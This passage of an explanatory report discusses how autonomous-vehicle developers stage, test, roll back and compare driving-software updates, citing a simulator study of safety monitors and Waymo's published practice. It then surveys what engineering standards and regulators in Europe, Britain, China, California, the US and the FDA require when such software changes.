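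Frequent updates therefore keep a fleet permanently in the early stages. If a developer on the nine-week schedule above released a new version every month, each version would be replaced before it reached the whole fleet. If each version independently had a 10% chance of a serious fault, a year of monthly releases would have a 72% chance of including at least one faulty version. Staging would limit how far each faulty version drove, but it would not make faults less common.

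### When to stop

In the simplest form of confidence bootstrapping, a single failure ends the release, because a version that has failed cannot be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this rule reasonable early on. If an acceptable car has one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, it has only a 0.1% chance of one in its first 100,000 kilometres. That chance rises to 10% after ten million kilometres and 50% after 70 million, so the rule would eventually stop almost every acceptable version.

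For more common failures, the developer can limit the number allowed in each stage. Suppose the current version would average two failures over the stage's distance. A rule that stops the release at the fifth failure would wrongly stop about 5% of equally safe candidates and correctly stop about 71% of those that fail three times as often. Waiting for the sixth failure reduces these figures to 1.7% and 55%. Because the limit applies to the stage's total, the developer can check the count every day without causing more false alarms. Repeatedly comparing the two versions' failure rates would require a sequential test.

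Completing a stage without reaching the limit is not enough to justify starting the next one. Under the first rule, a candidate that fails three times as often still completes the stage 29% of the time. The decision to continue should depend on evidence that the candidate is acceptable, with the stopping rule as a separate protection against obvious harm. Before the stage begins, the developer needs to set the evidence required to continue, the stopping rule, who can halt the release, and which single events are serious enough to halt it.

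### Returning to the old version

Stopping a release is most useful if the cars can quickly return to the previous software, a step called rollback. The old version must still work with the current map, sensors and other software on the car, so the developer should test the rollback as well as the update. The old version's safety record is relevant only if the map, sensors and other software have not changed much since.

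A fleet needs to be changed quickly because the harm continues until the last car has changed. Waymo's school-bus remedy was a new release. Installation began more than six weeks after the first known event and took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. Rolling back to the old version can avoid the time needed to write and test a repair, but not the time needed to notice the fault. A rollback also brings back any faults that the update had fixed, and it cannot help with a fault that the old version shares. Waymo's flooded-road recall, for example, covered software going back four years.

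### Comparing randomly assigned cars

A developer who compares the fleet before and after an update may mistake a change in driving conditions for an effect of the software. Suppose a fleet records 10 hard-braking events per 1,000 miles in September, is updated at the end of the month, and records 12 in October, when there is more rain. The update appears to have made hard braking 20% more common. But if a randomly chosen half of the cars had kept the old version and recorded 15 in October, compared with 12 for the updated half, the comparison would show that the update made hard braking 20% less common.

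Random assignment works because both versions then meet the same weather, school terms and roadworks, apart from differences due to chance. It also balances causes that nobody thought to measure, again apart from chance. For this to hold, the system that allocates trips has to ignore which version a car is running. If it sends the new version on easier trips, the comparison fails for the same reason as a before-and-after one, because the two versions face different conditions. The developer can also reassign the cars each day so that a few badly calibrated sensors don't distort one version's results.

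When both versions share the roads, a car running the new one might block a junction and force cars running the old one into difficult manoeuvres, which makes both versions look bad. Failures during the same storm are not independent, so the analyst has to treat them as a cluster. People who record incidents should preferably not know which version was driving, since they might look harder for the new version's mistakes.

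Limiting exposure also makes the comparison slower. For a fleet that drives four million miles a week and has 1.9 reported crashes per million miles (the human rate used earlier), the same approximation as before gives the following times to rule out a doubling of the crash rate with 80% power.

| Share of the fleet running the candidate | Time needed to rule out a doubling of reported crashes |
|---|---|
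| 5% | 36 weeks |
| 20% | 11 weeks |
| 50% | 7 weeks |

A developer might therefore start with 5% to catch severe faults, then move to an even split to measure smaller differences. Fatal crashes are just as rare under random assignment, so comparing their rates would still take decades.

### A safety monitor that stays the same

Staging would be easier if part of the car's safety depended on a separate monitor, of the kind described earlier, instead of on the learned policy. Bishop and colleagues describe a monitor that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect a fixed obstacle, and brakes if the car is approaching too fast. Engineers can leave such a simple function unchanged while they retrain the policy.

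This design also seems to require less testing. Suppose the policy creates one dangerous situation per 10,000 miles and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes. The car should then crash once per million miles, and the developer can measure the policy's rate of dangerous situations and the monitor's success rate much faster than the crash rate. After an update, it seems enough to measure how often the new policy creates dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the accident rate of automated cars appeared constant over time, but they do not think this finding justifies assuming a constant rate.

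The objection is that the monitor must handle different failures under a new policy. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tests this in a driving simulator. The researchers trained a network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved five versions during training. The monitor used lidar and no machine learning. Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares the second saved version with the fifth, which had trained for longer.

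| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, second version | Fifth version | Crashes the monitor prevented, second version | Fifth version | Crashes per km with monitor, second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
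| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer without the monitor in every kind of traffic, but less safe with it. With twice the vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. Further training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could correct and left more of those it could not. A developer who assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%.

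Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect can occur, not how often it does. Their simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and a mature policy might behave differently. The experiment also left out crashes that a monitor can cause, such as rear-end collisions after the car brakes hard for no reason. A policy that learns bolder manoeuvres could trigger more of these interventions, even if it would have completed the manoeuvres safely.

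The monitor was still useful, since every version crashed less with it than without it. But its success rate depends on the policy it monitors, so the developer has to test the two together after each update. Some protections carry over to new versions more reliably. For example, if a separate system reliably limits the car to 25 miles per hour during the first stages, it also limits the car's speed in any crash, whatever mistakes the policy makes.

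### What developers publish about their releases

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that before Waymo begins driverless service in a new area or set of conditions, the company simulates the candidate software on a set of scenarios and compares the collisions and serious injuries with its acceptance criteria. The analysis also records which scenarios came from earlier releases and which are new. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists safety-relevant software updates among the changes that receive the same twelve-criteria analysis as the original driverless service. When Waymo enters a new city, it compares the car's driving with a proven baseline, refines the software where needed and delivers the changes through regular releases, according to its *Safe routine ready autonomous driving in new cities* (2025).

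Waymo also stages its launches. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* reports that employees in San Francisco and Los Angeles rode in the new vehicles first, with public rides to follow. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that monitoring after deployment shows whether the cars meet the metrics on which the approval was based. Launching a new vehicle is a much bigger change than a routine update, so this example does not show how many cars receive an ordinary release first, or how long they run it before the other cars receive it.

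All of this is stated practice, and independent checks have mostly concerned other things. In a letter issued on 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and its Ojai vehicle (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had added information on keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars and protecting riders during disruptions. The approval did not cover the test results of a particular software release. The peer-reviewed crash comparisons measure the outcome of the whole programme, and NHTSA has examined individual releases only after something went wrong.

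Waymo published *Safe to Deploy* in June 2025 and the release with the school-bus fault followed in August, so that release is a rough test of the stated process. Either the company did not treat the change as safety-relevant, or its tests did not cover the situation well enough, or they covered it and the release passed anyway. The public recall documents do not show which of these happened.

Some robotics research groups have published their acceptance checks in detail. The systems in *SEES* and *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, described earlier, both keep the old policy if a new one fails its tests. But the researchers designed and ran those tests themselves, so these are also developers' accounts of their own work. Outsiders could check a release far better if the developer published the size and stopping limits of each stage before it began, and the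 number of failures under each version afterwards.

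## What do standards and regulators require when the software changes?

Developers choose most of their own release stages and stopping limits, but standards and laws set some requirements they must meet before releasing an update. Most of these rules require a change impact analysis, in which the developer identifies which functions the update could affect and which earlier test results still apply. Some also require a new approval or a report to an authority. Hardly any require the developer to show that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

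### Engineering standards and service history

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, applies the strict form of the "proven in use" argument described earlier. As Salako and colleagues explain, it accepts service history only from an identical system used under identical conditions. For changed software, the standard relies on impact analysis and repeated testing. Retesting the changed module may be enough at the lowest of the four safety levels, but the standard highly recommends revalidating the whole system at the top two.

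This grading helps little with a learned policy, because retraining rarely leaves a small changed module that an engineer could test on its own.

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, is more flexible about changes. A maker can keep the proven-in-use status of a changed component by showing that the change does not invalidate it. The standard also says how much service history is enough. For the most safety-critical components, the rate of potentially dangerous incidents has to be below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, that takes

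ln(1/0.3) × 1 billion ≈ 1.2 billion hours

without an incident. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would reach this in a little over three years. A driverless fleet that covers four million miles a week at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 144 years. The rule therefore suits a mass-produced brake controller much better than a driving policy that changes every few months.

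ISO 26262 also deals mainly with malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of a correctly working function, such as a network that runs as designed but misidentifies a school bus. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in vehicles. It covers training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring in service, and treats assurance as continuing after release. It sets no numerical limit on how much worse a retrained network may be than its predecessor.

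### Revising a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, divide a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the claim "the car waits for stopped school buses" might depend on three narrower claims: the perception software recognises the bus, the planner chooses to wait, and the brakes hold the car.

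The templates also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. An update can create both. If a developer retrains the perception network, the old test results came from weights that are no longer in the car, which undercuts the first narrow claim. If the candidate then drives past a bus in simulation, that result rebuts the main claim.

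The maker revises the safety case by starting from each changed part and following the argument upwards, marking every claim that relied on that part. Each marked claim needs new evidence or a reason why the old evidence still applies. The template for change has three main parts, which cover whether the agreed changes are adequate, whether engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and whether the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The infrastructure is easy to neglect, but a fault in the training or testing software can invalidate evidence about many versions at once.

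This procedure depends on knowing what a change affects. An engineer who did not foresee that Waymo's new predictions would change how its cars behave around school buses would have left the school-bus claim unmarked, and the revised case would have looked complete.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centers on the safety case and sets no required failure rate or number of test miles. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes the standard's main protection against an outdated case, the safety performance indicator. Each indicator is a measurement attached to a particular claim, and the claim has failed if the measurement crosses a set threshold. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, and others give earlier warning, such as the number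 of low-confidence detections by the network. Makers can update some indicators continuously and others after an event such as a major software release.

Herd and Heinemann show how such measurements could change the confidence in a claim. In their example, a network detected 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones (95.7%) in testing. Once the network is in use, confidence in the claim about its performance rises gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately when the indicator violates it. They chose this rule because it responds quickly, and they acknowledge that it departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. With an ordinary update, the first few violations after a long good record would barely lower confidence.

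A threshold is still an absolute limit. Suppose the limit for missed cones is 10%, the current version misses 3% and the candidate misses 9%. The candidate misses three times as many cones without violating the indicator, so the safety case remains valid by its own terms. To detect the deterioration, the maker would have to add a separate claim comparing the two versions.

### UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, extends this system to software updates. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time.

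The maker must have procedures to identify whether an update affects any approved system, whether it affects other systems needed for safe operation, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". For every update, the maker must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, the software versions before and after, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. The maker must also check that the update is compatible with each target vehicle's last known configuration. This is a substantial task because, as Bombarda and colleagues point out, owners may choose which updates to install, and a modern vehicle can contain 70 to 150 electronic control units.

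These requirements would give an investigator much of the information that is missing from public crash data. But the maker decides what the validation consists of and what counts as passing, as long as the authority considers the maker's processes appropriate. None of the requirements involves estimating either version's failure rate.

The regulation also defines an identification number for approved software, but the maker has to change it only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. If the maker judges that a retrained network does not change the approved characteristics, the number can stay the same. An analyst who sorted crashes by that number would then combine the two versions, although the maker's own register would distinguish them.

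The provision on restoring old software is also narrow. If an update fails or stops partway through installation, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. The provision does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly.

Regulators are still working out how to fit software updates into vehicle approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, from braking to driver assistance. Manufacturers could then obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road, and would avoid duplicating tests where possible. The responsible UN working party discussed the plan in September 2026 but had not adopted it.

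### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for mutual recognition, so each country has to put the rules into its own law.

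UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as approved, but the version with mutual recognition was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the agreement's 62 parties object, so 13 objections would stop it. No country that took part in the June vote opposed it.

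The rules require a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This makes sense for a technology that varies so much between makers, because a fixed set of tests would soon be outdated or makers would train their systems to pass it. But it also makes the rules' treatment of an update depend largely on how well each maker revises its safety case and how closely an authority examines the revision.

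The drafting group's future work includes "system updates and thresholds", a review of mutual recognition and the practical details of monitoring in service, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The thresholds probably determine how large a change must be before it needs a fresh approval. They matter more under mutual recognition, because one lenient authority could approve updates for cars in dozens of countries. At a separate UN group on AI in vehicles, a presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed adding an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and updates.

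### The European Union, Britain, China and California

EU law already combines Regulation 156 with its own approval rules for driverless vehicles. When a change affects the approved documents, the maker has to inform the authority, which decides whether new tests are needed. These rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently amended in March 2026 by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The original version gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accidents involving ordinary vehicles. At 25 miles per hour, that is a little over a third of the death rate for human drivers in the US. Supporting a claim to meet the target with driving records alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. Meeting the target, like meeting any human benchmark, does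 not show whether an update is less safe than the previous version.

Britain also uses a human benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government plans to implement the full system in 2027. For update procedures, Britain's approval authority refers manufacturers to ISO 24089 as the standard closest to Regulation 156 (Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*).

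China gives its regulator more control over individual updates. Under 2021 guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, makers must register over-the-air updates before releasing them, and may not use one to add or change an automated-driving function without approval. The ministry is also preparing a compulsory standard for automated driving based on the UN rules, with more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). According to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), by June the ministry had finished drafting the standard, which includes standardised test scenarios, and the approval process was under way. A fixed set of scenarios would make it easy to compare two versions, but if the standard only required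 each version to pass, the second could still perform worse than the first.

California controls where and when driverless cars operate more than which software they run. Under deployment rules adopted in 2018, a company applies for a permit that specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars will drive, and it needs further approval to go beyond them. Retraining a policy within those conditions does not by itself require a new permit. However, the company must certify that it will update its software when traffic law changes and its maps when the roads change. In 2026 the state also restricted where Waymo could drive by banning its cars from freeways.

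### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover things like brakes and airbags but do not test how well an automated system drives. A maker can therefore send a new driving policy to its whole fleet without first getting approval from NHTSA. Bombarda and colleagues mention a recent Jeep update, not involving driverless cars, that caused vehicles to lose drive power.

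The main legal control operates after the update. If a maker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker has to report it to NHTSA within five working days of the decision, notify owners and fix it free of charge. The remedy in a recall can be another software update, and every car may already have it when the maker files the report, as in Waymo's school-bus recall.

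A maker must report a defect even if it fixes the defect quickly. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent out an update to help its driver-assistance software detect emergency lights in the dark. These reports create a public record of at least some harmful versions, which is valuable because ordinary releases leave no such record.

The remedy is a new version, so it can cause a regression too. The maker describes it in the report but does not need NHTSA's approval to install it, and does not have to show statistically that it is safer than the faulty version or the one before that. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a better remedy if the first was inadequate. Urgent remedies can therefore go out quickly, but a poor one is detected only through further incidents.

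### Plans approved in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs another review. Manufacturers that want to retrain their software regularly would therefore have to apply repeatedly or update it very rarely. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make specified changes later without applying again. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices two years later.

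A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with acceptance criteria and statistical methods fixed in advance. The third is an impact assessment, which compares the device with and without each change and considers the combined effect of all the changes. If a modified version fails the agreed tests, the maker may not release it under the plan. A change outside the plan needs the usual review.

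Of these regimes, the FDA's comes closest to requiring a statistical comparison between versions. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a maker with an approved plan must follow its plan to use the exemption. When another device seeks clearance on the grounds that it is equivalent to an existing one, the law requires its maker to compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one modified later under a plan. This blocks one way that small losses could accumulate from product to product, but whether they accumulate across a product's own updates still depends on the comparisons in its plan.

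The law on predetermined change control plans covers medical devices generally, including those that act on the patient, and in August 2024 the FDA published draft guidance on plans for devices beyond AI. But most of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised analyse medical images. These are comparatively easy to test, because two versions can read the same thousand scans and neither version's answer changes the next scan.

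A device that controls an insulin pump is more like a driving policy, because each dose changes the patient's later glucose readings. Old recordings therefore have the same limits as recorded drives. A plan for such a device would need a validated simulator of the patient or a trial with real patients, along with narrow limits on what retraining may change. The FDA can authorise such a plan, but its approval of plans for image software is little evidence that the approach works for devices that control treatment.

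The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly allows for planned changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn. If the provider specified a change in its original assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment. These provisions largely do not apply to vehicles that need type approval.

### Should a comparison be compulsory?

| Regime | Must an authority agree before an update? | Is a statistical comparison with the previous version required? |
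|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | No, although customers or certifiers may require it | No |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No, the maker chooses its own measures |
| UN Regulation 156 | Only if the update affects an approval | No |
| UN automated-driving rules | Thresholds still under discussion | None in the published summaries |
| EU | If the update affects the approved documents | No, the indicative target comes from human driving |
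| Britain | If the authorisation has to change | No, the benchmark is a competent human driver |
| China | Yes, for automated-driving functions | None in the 2021 guidance |
| California | If the permitted driving conditions change | No |
| US federal vehicle law | No | No |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, once for the whole plan | Usually some comparison, under the agreed protocol |

The best argument for a compulsory comparison is that the existing rules depend on impact analysis, which is weakest for retrained networks. Running both versions on the same scenarios can reveal a regression that nobody predicted, if the scenarios include the situation where it occurs. A comparison also protects the public from losing safety they already have, whereas absolute targets and human benchmarks do not. Regulation 156 already requires much of the record-keeping, since makers have to document the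 software before and after each update.

The main objection is that serious failures are too rare. At the crash rates used earlier, ruling out a doubling of injury crashes requires driving about 63 million miles with each version. An authority that demanded this before every release would end regular updates. It could instead accept evidence from more common events or simulated failures, but makers would then have a strong incentive to improve those measures whether or not crashes fell.

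Comparing an update only with the version it replaces can also treat companies unfairly. Suppose one company's cars fail twice per million miles, another's fail 20 times, and an authority lets an update raise the failure rate by up to 25%. The first company could not release an update that fails three times per million miles, but the second could release one that fails 22 times. The authority would therefore also need an absolute limit, and perhaps some allowance for companies far below it.

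Frequent testing would also change how companies release software. If a good update has an 80% chance of passing, a company that releases one every month has only a 7% chance of passing all 12 tests in a year. The company would have reason to combine many changes into a few large releases, which makes a regression harder to trace. Urgent repairs would need an exemption, and companies might describe ordinary updates as urgent to qualify.

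These objections apply most strongly to a requirement based on crash rates. They are weaker against a rule that both versions be tested in the same groups of simulated scenarios, with margins an authority approved beforehand, because that takes computing time instead of years of driving. The FDA's plans show that a regulator can agree to tests and criteria before it knows which version they will apply to. A vehicle authority would have a harder job because it would also have to judge whether the maker's simulator is good enough, and the maker would usually know far more about that simulator.
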